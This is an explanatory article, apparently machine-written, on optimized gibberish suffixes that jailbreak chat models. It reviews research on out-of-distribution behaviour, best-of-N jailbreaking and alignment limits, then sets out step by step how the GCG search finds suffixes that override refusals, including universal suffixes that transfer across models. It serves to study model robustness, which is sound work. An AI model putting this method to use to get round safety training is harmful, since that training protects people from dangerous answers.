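# Optimized Nonsense Suffixes That Make Language Models Give Harmful Answers

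## The intuition that meaningless input gets harmless output

Companies that release chatbots train them to refuse harmful requests, so a user who asks how to build a bomb gets an apology instead of instructions. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer search can find text that undoes the refusal. The user sends the same request with a suffix, a short string of gibberish made of word pieces and punctuation, added at the end, and the model answers. Earlier methods of getting around refusals, known as jailbreaks, required a person to write a scenario that misled the model, whereas the suffix tells no story that a person could read.

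Most people would expect a language model to answer a meaningless message with a meaningless reply or a polite question about what the sender wanted, both of which are harmless. Experiments on neural networks support much of this expectation. Whether the suffixes refute it depends on exactly how we state it.

### How a chat model takes in a message

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens x₁, …, xₙ, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the input makes sense. Unlike a compiler, which rejects a malformed program with an error message, a language model computes next-token probabilities for any sequence,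 so it always produces some reply to gibberish.

The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet, which includes a lot of objectionable material. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. Safety training, the part that teaches refusal, leaves most of what the model learned earlier in place, including the ability to write the answers it is now trained to refuse.

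A chat model receives the user's message inside a template of fixed tokens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual template, in which a marker opens the user's turn, the message follows, and further markers end the turn and open the assistant's reply. A system prompt with general instructions often comes first. The user controls only the message, so a suffix has to sit between the request and the marker that ends the user's turn.

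Researchers score a suffix by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers when the suffix is added. They judge what counts as an answer by hand, with a list of refusal phrases or with another model. Arditi and colleagues report rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests that comes with its own classifier for judging answers. Meta's Llama-2 7B, a model from 2023, answered 0.0% of the requests with no suffix and 34.5% with suffixes from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method of Zou and colleagues. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.5%. GCG built a separate suffix for each request.

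Such suffixes and random strings of tokens are both out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. The intuition amounts to a claim about how neural networks respond to these inputs.

### Three things the intuition can claim

The intuition can mean three things. The mildest version, the typical-case claim, is that a chat model will almost certainly give a harmless reply to a random string of tokens. The stronger no-exceptions claim is that no nonsense string, however carefully chosen, gets a harmful reply. The incompetence claim is that a model may go wrong on input far from its training data, but only because its abilities break down there, so it may babble or repeat itself but will not do anything harmful competently.

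Let h(x) be 1 if the reply to the string x is harmful and 0 if it is not. (If x is a suffix, it is attached to a harmful request, and the reply is harmful if it answers the request.) The typical-case claim is that h(x) averages close to 0 over some distribution of nonsense strings. The no-exceptions claim is that h(x) = 0 for every x. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens. If one in a trillion of these strings got a harmful reply, someone trying strings at random would almost never find one, but there would still be about 10⁷⁸ of them.

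### Networks that fall back on a constant answer

The best support for the intuition comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023). Kang and colleagues found that as inputs moved away from the training data, networks' predictions tended to drift towards one fixed value. That value was close to the optimal constant solution, the best prediction a network can make without seeing the input. This finding contrasted with the prevailing belief in machine learning that networks behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs and are often wrong with high confidence.

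For training labels y₁, …, y_N and a measure L of prediction error, the optimal constant solution is

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

The formula depends only on the labels, not the inputs. If a network learns to sort photographs from 60 pictures of cats and 40 of dogs, its best constant output is 60% cat and 40% dog. For a network that predicts a number under squared error, the best constant is the average of the training labels. If the network also predicts its own uncertainty, the best constant is that average with a wide margin around it.

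Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches of the same objects, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure the shift, they trained a small separate classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. They used its average confidence as a score, which ranged from 0.5, when it could not tell the inputs apart, to 1. As the score rose, the network's predictions moved closer to the optimal constant solution, on average over the test set. This held for three error measures, and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind language models. Networks that predict their own uncertainty also predicted more of it as the shift grew. The optimal constant solution requires this increase, which rules out the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink on unfamiliar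 inputs.

The explanation lies in the activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming activations by a matrix of learned weights. Activations from unfamiliar inputs lined up poorly with the directions that the weights pick out, so the signal shrank as it passed through the later layers. The output then came mostly from the bias terms, constants that a layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues calculated the output with the signal set to zero, leaving only these constants, and found that it was close to the optimal constant solution.

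They also report two exceptions. In one, they altered images of handwritten digits using gradients, which show how each pixel affects the classifier's error. The altered images scored as further out of distribution than ordinary ones, yet the predictions lay further from the constant and the activations were larger. They suggest that optimization may align the input with the network's weights. In the other exception, which involved no optimization, a network that estimated age from photographs of faces predicted higher ages as speckled noise increased, perhaps because the noise resembled the uneven texture it had learned to associate with wrinkles.

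The evidence for chat models is indirect. Only one of the eight datasets contained text, which was Amazon reviews, and the network labelled these rather than generating text. To widen the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the network had mislabelled. A request with a suffix is also an odd case for their hypothesis, since half of it is an ordinary sentence.

### Whether the default is a cautious one

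A network that falls back on a constant output is safe only if that output is safe. Kang and colleagues used this to get cautious decisions in a game where a network sorts images into ten classes, earning 1 point for a right answer, losing 4 for a wrong one, and getting 0 if it abstains. They trained one network to predict the points each choice would bring. Averaged over the training data, any given class is right a tenth of the time, so its expected score is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, while abstaining always scores 0. The network falls back on these averages, which favour abstaining, so it abstained more often as the images grew noisier. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right class, fell back on a different default and almost never abstained. Across four datasets, the two scored about the same on familiar images, and the cautious network did better as the images became less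 familiar.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found much the same in a language model. They finetuned Llama-2 7B on trivia questions and varied the training answers for questions it did not already know. When they used the true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar. When they used "I don't know", it gave that reply more often instead. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model to have a safe default, but the experiments tested well-formed questions about obscure facts, not gibberish.

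Chat models do seem to respond harmlessly to gibberish, usually by saying that the message makes no sense and asking what the user meant. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on garbled 40-token prompts in a mixture of scripts. In the replies it prints, models typically describe the text as unreadable and often ask for clarification, but these are selected examples and cannot show how common such replies are. The paper's data on reply length are more systematic. For OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the median reply to a randomly drawn prompt was 66 tokens, or a few sentences. Most prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 got no reply because the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Older models behaved similarly, at least sometimes. In *Talking Nonsense* (2024), a study of gibberish prompts, a Llama chat model called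 one prompt a cryptic message and offered an interpretation.

### Average strings and worst strings

All of this concerns the claim about typical inputs. Kang and colleagues averaged their distances over whole test sets, so a few inputs that behaved quite differently would barely have changed the result.

A model's average response to nonsense can hide rare malfunctions. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often a garbled prompt sets off a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which is costly even if its content is harmless. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was about 1 prompt in 3,000, so a test of a thousand random prompts would probably have missed the problem. They found these cases by repeatedly keeping the tenth of the prompts with the longest replies and making variations on them. The rates varied widely between models, from about 0.4% for Qwen3-14B to all 200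 prompts tested on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Generating the gibberish from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so "typical nonsense" has no definite meaning unless the method of generating it is specified.

Refuting the typical-case claim would require showing that harmful replies are common among strings drawn from a stated distribution, so a suffix that a search found after trying thousands of candidates has no bearing on it. A single string is enough evidence against the no-exceptions claim, whether it was found by luck or by search, provided the model refuses the same request without it. A defender could then reply only that the string is nonsense to people but means something to the model. Random testing could refute the no-exceptions claim but could never establish it. A thousand harmless replies in a row show, with 95% confidence, that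 the rate of harmful ones is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3 × 10⁸⁷ of 10⁹⁰ strings to get harmful replies.

### Incompetent and competent failure

The incompetence claim depends on a distinction from research on AI agents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" for a system that acts incompetently out of distribution, and "goal misgeneralization" for one that competently pursues an unintended goal there. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin. On new levels, it could still get through the level skillfully but no longer pursued the coin. The 2022 paper also cites a conjecture closer to the case of suffixes, that goal misgeneralization may be why InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI,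 gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes.

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a fictional debate between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains an argument for the incompetence claim. The optimist, Simplicia, points to the repetition trap, in which a language model without chat training keeps repeating the same phrase. The model loses its abilities along with its good behaviour, and its output serves no malign goal and could be produced by a three-line program. The pessimist, Doomimir, answers that good results near the training data never showed that the model had taken on anyone's preferences, and that nobody knows what goes on inside it when the output looks like garbage. Simplicia's argument is stronger for the repetition trap, but models fall into that trap by accident, so we can learn little from it about inputs that somebody has optimized.

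Nearly all the malfunctions that Eshra and colleagues report are failures of competence. One DeepSeek model wrote that it was confused and needed to stop, then continued for more than 17,000 tokens. OLMo-3-7B ended one reply with an unbroken run of lion emoji. Such output does a little harm because the tokens cost money, but no one could use it to hurt anybody.

If a suffix worked as advertised, the model would fail competently. It would still understand the request, recall the relevant facts and set them out in order, but it would not refuse. A harmful answer therefore refutes the incompetence claim only if it is correct and usable. Whether an attack success rate shows this depends on the judge. The simplest judges count any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, which would include the lion emoji. Arditi and colleagues note that this method does not check whether the reply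 is coherent or contains anything harmful.

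## Random, selected and optimized nonsense

If one string in a trillion worked as a suffix, as supposed above, someone typing strings at random would need roughly 700 billion tries for an even chance of hitting one. A computer search can find one far sooner because it does not have to choose strings at random. Counting strings cannot show whether a real model has any working suffixes, but theory and experiment both bear on that question.

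### Why a search can find what chance cannot

A program searching for a suffix needs a way to measure progress before the model complies. It can use the probability that the model's response opens with words of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Most changes to a suffix raise or lower this probability slightly while the model still refuses, so the program can keep the changes that raise it. If each position in the suffix affected the probability independently, the program could find the best of all 10⁹⁰ strings by testing 32,000 tokens at each of 20 positions, or 640,000 tests in all. This is a best case, because tokens in a real model interact.

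In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared guided search with random sampling on transformers of one, two and four layers, small enough to run billions of times. They fed each model about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, such as jumbled English words or hexadecimal characters. They then picked output tokens that the model had ranked first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion of these inputs, and tested how well several methods could estimate those rates from only 65,536 runs. In that many runs, random sampling has less than a 1% chance of finding an output that occurs once in ten million inputs.

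The best methods drew inputs from a tilted distribution q, which favours inputs that give the target token t a high score. They then corrected for the tilt:

Pr[M(x) = t] = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) · 1{M(x) = t} ].

Here M(x) is the token the model outputs, p is the original distribution, and the last factor is 1 when the output is t and 0 otherwise. An input that is a thousand times more likely under q than under p gets a thousandth of the weight. At all three model sizes, the search methods, one of which adapts GCG, estimated the rates better than methods that only extrapolated from random samples, and plain sampling did worst. The experiment supports the arithmetic of rare strings but provides little evidence about refusals, because the outputs were single tokens and the models had no safety training.

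Rare inputs can't always be found. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that hashes its input with SHA-256, a cryptographic scrambling function. We would know roughly how often each output occurs, but nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given output, because finding an input that comes close doesn't help narrow the search.

### The model as a mixture of two authors

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a behaviour rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

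P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the small weight of the ill-behaved one before the model has read anything. We can think of the components as two authors, either of whom might be writing the text. As the model reads a prompt s, the odds that the ill-behaved author is writing change by Bayes' rule:

odds after s = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the odds start at one in a million, the log odds are about −13.8. A string that raises the log odds by 14 brings the odds to about 1.2, a probability of about 55%. A second increase of the same size would make the ill-behaved author almost certain.

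The theorem assumes that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). It also assumes that:

- α is greater than zero;
- the ill-behaved component has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever prompt comes before;
- each further sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component adds more than β to the log odds on average.

Then for any ε > 0, however small, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs a length of only

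(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences.

With α at one in a million, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Because the formula is logarithmic, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer gives the developer little extra protection, adding only 1.4 sentences to the length guaranteed to be enough. Generating 1,000 replies and showing the user only the best-behaved one adds the same amount.

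Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama-2 13B chat. They could not extract an ill-behaved component from the model, so they finetuned a copy to write disagreeable statements and fed its sentences to the ordinary chat model. The chat model began behaving badly after about three sentences, roughly as their fitted curve predicted. A system prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was about five times smaller for the version without chat training, so they conjectured that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

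The assumption that α is positive is the easiest to grant, since a language model gives every string some probability above zero. The other two assumptions are stronger. The ill-behaved author must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, including a plea to stop, and the two authors must remain distinguishable however long the text gets, because the log odds stop growing once they write alike. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and a harmful answer usually takes many.

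The prompts constructed in the theorem are readable, not gibberish, because they are passages that the ill-behaved component would plausibly produce. But Bayes' rule applies to any string, and the shift in the odds depends only on the ratio of the string's probabilities under the two components. A gibberish string might have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁶ under the well-behaved component and 10⁻⁸⁰ under the ill-behaved one. It would shift the log odds by 13.8 even though neither component would ever realistically produce it, but the theorem does not prove that such strings exist.

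The same mathematics may explain why people rarely cause such shifts by accident. Over text drawn from the well-behaved component, the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) averages at most 1, so a shift of 14 or more can happen at most about once in 1.2 million draws. This limit does not cover random gibberish, which comes from neither component.

### How much a few tokens can force

A more direct approach is to pick an output and search for tokens that produce it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) did this in *What's the Magic Word?* with Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, none of which had chat training. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target token, and searched for up to ten tokens that would make the target the model's most likely next token when placed before the passage.

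When the target was the word that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time across 5,000 passages. For the model's 75 most likely next tokens, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. In the hardest test, which drew targets evenly from the whole ranking of tokens by likelihood, the success rate for Falcon-7b was 46%. Among the targets the search reached, a low initial rank did not mean that a longer string was needed, and four or fewer tokens were enough for some of the least likely targets in the vocabulary. All these rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed strings that work.

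In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) set the harder task of making the model's whole next-token distribution match a chosen one. They found it easier to match distributions that put nearly all the probability on one token, or spread it almost evenly over many, than those in between. A search that tries to force the first word of an agreement aims to put nearly all the probability on one token, so its target is one of the easier ones.

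Both experiments concern a single step of generation, but a harmful answer runs to hundreds of tokens. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the stack of layers in a typical transformer is surjective, meaning that some input exists for every possible output, for almost any weights that training might produce.

The main step of the proof uses the form of a transformer layer, g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x, where LN is a normalization step that rescales its input to a standard size. Because the input to f is bounded, f(LN(x)) is never longer than some fixed length R. To produce a chosen output y, we need an x for which x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies within distance R of y, so it maps the ball of radius R around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself leaves some point unmoved, and that point is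 the input we need. A stack of such layers can therefore also produce any chosen output. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated this by finding inputs for which the final layer of GPT-2, a much older model, decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article.

The inputs in this proof, however, can be any vectors, while a user can supply only tokens, each of which has one fixed vector. A chatbot also feeds each token it generates back in as input. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that when the network's output returns as input in this way, even for two steps, the combined map is never surjective. Their main theorem therefore does not show that a suffix exists for every harmful answer. It also gives no practical way to find the inputs it proves exist.

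Most long outputs cannot be produced by any short suffix. If the request is fixed and the model always picks its most likely token, each suffix produces only one reply, so suffixes of 20 tokens can produce at most 10⁹⁰ different replies. There are about 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, so at most one in 10³⁶⁰ of them can be a reply.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, proved a similar limit that holds even if the input can be any vectors at all. A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so m input vectors of d numbers each can produce at most

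(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs, where r limits the size of the vectors and ε is the smallest difference that the model registers. The number of possible outputs of length n grows exponentially with n, so beyond a length proportional to m, almost all are unreachable. They tested this by optimizing one to five input vectors to make models reproduce set passages. Success stayed high up to a certain length and then dropped sharply, and that length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The theoretical limit was about 5 to 20 times higher than the measured one, depending on the model and on the assumptions behind the calculation.

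This offers developers little reassurance, because nearly all the unreachable outputs are jumbles of tokens that nobody wants, and passages from books stayed reachable at greater lengths than random strings did. A suffix also doesn't need to specify the whole answer. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, an attacker who had to spell out the harmful text in advance would learn nothing from getting it back. Suffix attacks force only a short opening, and the model generates the rest using information it learned in training.

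### A hundred tries and ten thousand

Selection can work without any sign of progress if success is common enough. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 requests from HarmBench and randomly scrambled letters, altered characters and switched capitals. They sent a model up to 10,000 variants of each request, stopping at the first harmful answer. They did not use the results of earlier variants to create later ones. GPT-4o judged the replies, and people checked every one it flagged. An answer counted if it gave relevant information, even if it was incomplete.

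The altered requests remain readable, so the experiment tests selection among random changes, not the effect of meaningless text. Random gibberish added after an intact request has much less effect. When Arditi and colleagues used it as a control, the internal signs of refusal largely remained.

The requests almost always failed when sent once and unaltered. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one request in 159 (0.6%), and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. With 100 variants per request, the attack success rate was 41% on Claude and 50% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the run cost about $9. With 10,000 variants, the rate reached 78% on Claude, 89% on GPT-4o and 50% on Gemini. All three models are from 2024.

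The share of requests answered rises slowly between 100 and 10,000 tries, which shows that requests differ greatly in how easily a random change gets them answered. If every variant of every request had the same chance p of success, the share answered after N tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Claude's 41% after 100 tries would put p at about 0.5%, and almost every request would then be answered within 1,000 tries. But about a fifth were still unanswered after 10,000. The requests that were hardest to get answered were largely the same across models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

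Hughes and colleagues described the rise with a power law, −log(ASR) = aN⁻ᵇ, where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 tries predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A curve of this form through the two Claude figures gives roughly 4% after one altered try and 18% after ten. These estimates are extrapolations to far fewer tries than the two figures cover, and the researchers' fits left out the first five data points.

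*Escaping Alignment* (2026) casts doubt on the formula, reporting that success does not follow a clean power law. Halder and colleagues had described a switch to faster, exponential growth at large N, but *Escaping Alignment* finds that the limited size of the datasets could explain the switch. Averaging over requests with very different success rates can produce something close to a power law, so the curve need not reflect any special mechanism inside the model. Extrapolating to millions of tries is also risky, because the result then depends on the few requests with the lowest success rates.

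Some of the success comes from randomness in the replies rather than from the altered text. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same message can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore also sent each unaltered request 500 times. On three leading models, 500 altered versions succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as 500 identical copies, so the changes to the text matter a lot. In another test, they had the models pick the most likely token each time, which removes nearly all the randomness. Success after 10,000 tries fell by only 0.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

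Chance still affects the result when a successful variant is sent again. With the usual random sampling, variants that had worked once got a harmful answer on average 46% of the time from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues found no clear pattern in which changes worked for which requests, and when they asked the models to describe the variants, the descriptions did not distinguish successful variants from unsuccessful ones.

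## How the search finds a suffix

GCG builds each attempt on the last one, unlike the scrambled requests of Hughes and colleagues, which were independent guesses. It checks which changes to the suffix make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. Zou and colleagues built the method from techniques that other researchers had published since 2017, mostly to study models or to fool much simpler ones.

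### What the search tries to lower

GCG measures this likelihood by the loss, the negative log probability that the model gives to the target response:

L = −log p(target response | prompt and suffix).

The prompt is everything the model reads before it replies except the suffix, including the request and the chat template tokens. The loss is 4.6 when the target has a probability of 1%, 0.7 at 50%, and 0 at 100%. The model produces one token at a time, so the target's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a target has ten tokens at 90% each, its probability is about 35% and its loss is about 1.05. A program can get all ten probabilities by running the model once on the prompt, suffix and target together, without generating a reply and judging it.

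The choice of target matters a lot. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse all requests for limericks, and an attacker wants one about a teapot. Zou and colleagues would use the target "Sure, here is a limerick about a teapot". They give two reasons for not using a complete answer instead. First, many limericks would satisfy the request, and the model may give most of them a higher probability than the one the attacker picked. Second, the opening can be adapted to a request about a giraffe by changing the noun, while a complete limerick would have to be replaced.

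It would be easier to find a suffix that makes the model begin with just "Sure", but that suffix might work only by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke, which the model would agree to do. Repeating the request in the target makes this much harder, because a model that is about to tell a joke is unlikely to begin by restating the original request.

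The loss measures only the opening of the reply, so the method relies on the model to continue as it began. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that once a reply starts with harmful text, the model generally goes on producing it without further help. There were exceptions, so a low loss makes a harmful answer likely but does not guarantee one. For example, after a search forced the chat model Vicuna to open with an insult, it added that it was kidding and offered its assistance.

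### One round of the search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, finding the best single-token swap in a 20-token suffix by testing every option would take about 640,000 runs of the model. GCG needs fewer runs because it uses gradients to estimate which swaps are worth testing.

Gradients describe the effect of small, continuous changes, and tokens do not come in fractions. The way around this is to write each token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the list by a table of learned numbers, the embedding matrix, picks out the row that represents the token in the model's later calculations. The multiplication works equally well on a list with 0.9 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would stand for a blend of two tokens that no user could type. The loss therefore has a slope with respect to every entry in the list,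 and the slopes give an estimate for a complete swap:

change in L when token b replaces token a ≈ g_b − g_a,

where g_a and g_b are the slopes for the two tokens at that position. A single backward pass, the calculation that developers use to get gradients during training, yields the slopes for all 32,000 tokens at all 20 positions. It requires white-box access.

Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of the method, start with a row of exclamation marks as the suffix. In the original experiments, each round then went as follows:

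1. Compute the slopes for every token at every position of the current suffix.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most promising slopes. This leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random.
4. Make each swap in its own copy of the suffix, and run the model to get the exact loss.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and begin the next round with it.

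In the experiments, the search ran for 500 rounds and computed exact scores for 256,000 candidates. Testing every possible swap in each round would have required scoring 320 million.

An invented case shows why the fourth step is necessary. Suppose the current suffix gives the limerick target a loss of 3.0, or a probability of about 5%, and the random draw includes these three swaps:

| Swap | Predicted change | Predicted loss | Exact loss | Exact probability |
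|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.5% |
| B | −0.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 11% |
| C | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.7% |

GCG keeps swap B, which more than doubles the probability of the target. A program that relied on the gradient alone would have picked A, which slightly lowers that probability.

Errors like the one for swap A arise because the estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the old token and the new one. This assumption is less reliable when the two tokens' embeddings are far apart. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how well the predicted order of the shortlisted swaps matched their real order. Agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When they penalized candidates whose embeddings were far from the current token's, agreement rose to 0.285, which suggests that distance accounts for part of the error.

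That measurement covers only the order within the shortlist, so it doesn't show whether the shortlist is better than a random selection of tokens. Li and colleagues still regard the gradient as a meaningful but imperfect signal.

Changing one token at a time can also get the search stuck. Changing two tokens together might lower the loss a great deal even though changing either one alone raises it, and the search is then unlikely to make either change. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. When they ran searches in parallel from different starting texts, the final losses often differed drastically. As Zou and colleagues describe the algorithm, GCG makes the best of the 512 swaps even if all of them raise the loss, so it can sometimes escape when it gets stuck. But it keeps no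 record of the suffixes it has scored, and Li and colleagues found that about 6% of them were repeats.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

The procedure so far produces a suffix for a single request. To get one that works on many, Zou and colleagues add up the losses:

L_total(s) = Σⱼ −log p(targetⱼ | requestⱼ and s).

The suffix s is the same for every request, but each request has its own target. For a request to write a limerick about a giraffe, the target would be "Sure, here is a limerick about a giraffe". The program limits each request's gradient to a fixed length so that no single request dominates, then adds the gradients to draw up the shortlist of swaps. It then adds the exact losses across requests and chooses the swap with the lowest total.

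Optimizing the suffix on all the requests from the start gave worse results than starting with one and adding the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues used 25 requests. Once all 25 are in the sum, each round needs 12,800 runs of the model for exact scoring, up from 512 with one request.

The sum can also run over several models, which is how they made the suffixes they tried on closed chatbots. This is easiest when the models share a vocabulary, because the 500th slope then refers to the same token in each and the program can simply add the gradients. The two Vicuna models they used, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, share a vocabulary.

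### The searches that came before

The one-hot estimate dates from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which used it to fool a program that sorted news stories by topic. The program read text letter by letter, so the search swapped letters instead of words. In a story about Soweto, a South African township, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the program's answer from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. When the search could change up to a tenth of the characters, it made the program give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. People sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals. The search ranked changes by the estimate alone, so it didn't have to run the program once for every possible change.

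Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that worked on any input. Their search lowered the average loss over batches of examples, much as GCG later did over batches of requests. They also scored the leading candidates exactly instead of relying on the estimate alone. Three unrelated words placed in front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 46% with one word and to 13% with ten.

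Wallace and colleagues then wrote thirty racist statements as targets and found a nonsensical six-token string that made GPT-2 more likely to produce such statements. Of 100 texts that GPT-2 generated after the string, 63 contained explicit racism. The string included the name of an ethnic group, but that word by itself led to explicit racism in only 2% of texts. The full string also led to explicit racism in 58% of texts from a version of GPT-2 three times the size, which the search had not used. Nonsense could therefore lead to fluent harmful text, but we can learn little about refusals from this result because GPT-2 had no safety training for the string to overcome.

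GCG's closest predecessor, *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020), was designed to find out what language models had learned, not to attack them. Shin and colleagues suspected that prompts written by people underestimated what the models had learned. Their program picked one position in the prompt, used gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, scored each of them exactly and kept the best. The model RoBERTa judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with 85.2% accuracy using a handwritten prompt, and 91.4% using the program's prompt, a jumble of unrelated words. On a test of factual recall, the program's prompts got 43.3% of answers right, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier prompts.

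GCG differs from AutoPrompt only in that it spreads each round's exact tests over the whole suffix, while AutoPrompt runs them all at a single position. If that position already holds a good token, AutoPrompt wastes the round.

In mid-2023, success against chat models still looked unlikely. Carlini and colleagues had just tried two existing searches on Vicuna, letting each choose 30 tokens to make the model produce a toxic word or phrase. The better one, a relative of AutoPrompt named ARCA, succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 84% on GPT-2. One obstacle was the chat template, which places fixed tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, between the tokens the search controls and the reply. In earlier experiments, the search had controlled the tokens immediately before the reply.

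Results like these could mean that safety training had made Vicuna robust, or that the searches were poor. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built puzzles that they knew had solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, tried up to a million token strings in front of each one, and noted which next tokens GPT-2 produced only very rarely, so each of these tokens had at least one known string that produced it. They then tested whether the search methods could find such a string. ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. The other method, GBDA, solved 3.1% and 9.5%.

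The searches were therefore missing strings that existed, and their failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues also tested chat models that accept pictures. A program can adjust pixels continuously instead of swapping tokens, and ordinary gradient methods made all four models they tried give toxic replies 100% of the time. Partly because of this result, they conjectured that a better search over text might succeed too. GCG appeared the following month, with Carlini and Nasr among its inventors.

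### What GCG achieved in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark they made for the purpose. It contains 500 harmful strings, averaging 16 tokens, which the model must reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful requests, for which a suffix succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. A person sometimes had to judge whether it had. The researchers used the first 100 items of each list for the tests on single strings and requests. To test universality, they optimized one suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others.

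The two models were Vicuna-7B, which its developers had finetuned on replies from ChatGPT, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt and GCG ran the same number of exact tests per round.

| Model | Method | Exact strings | Separate suffix for each request | One suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
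| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

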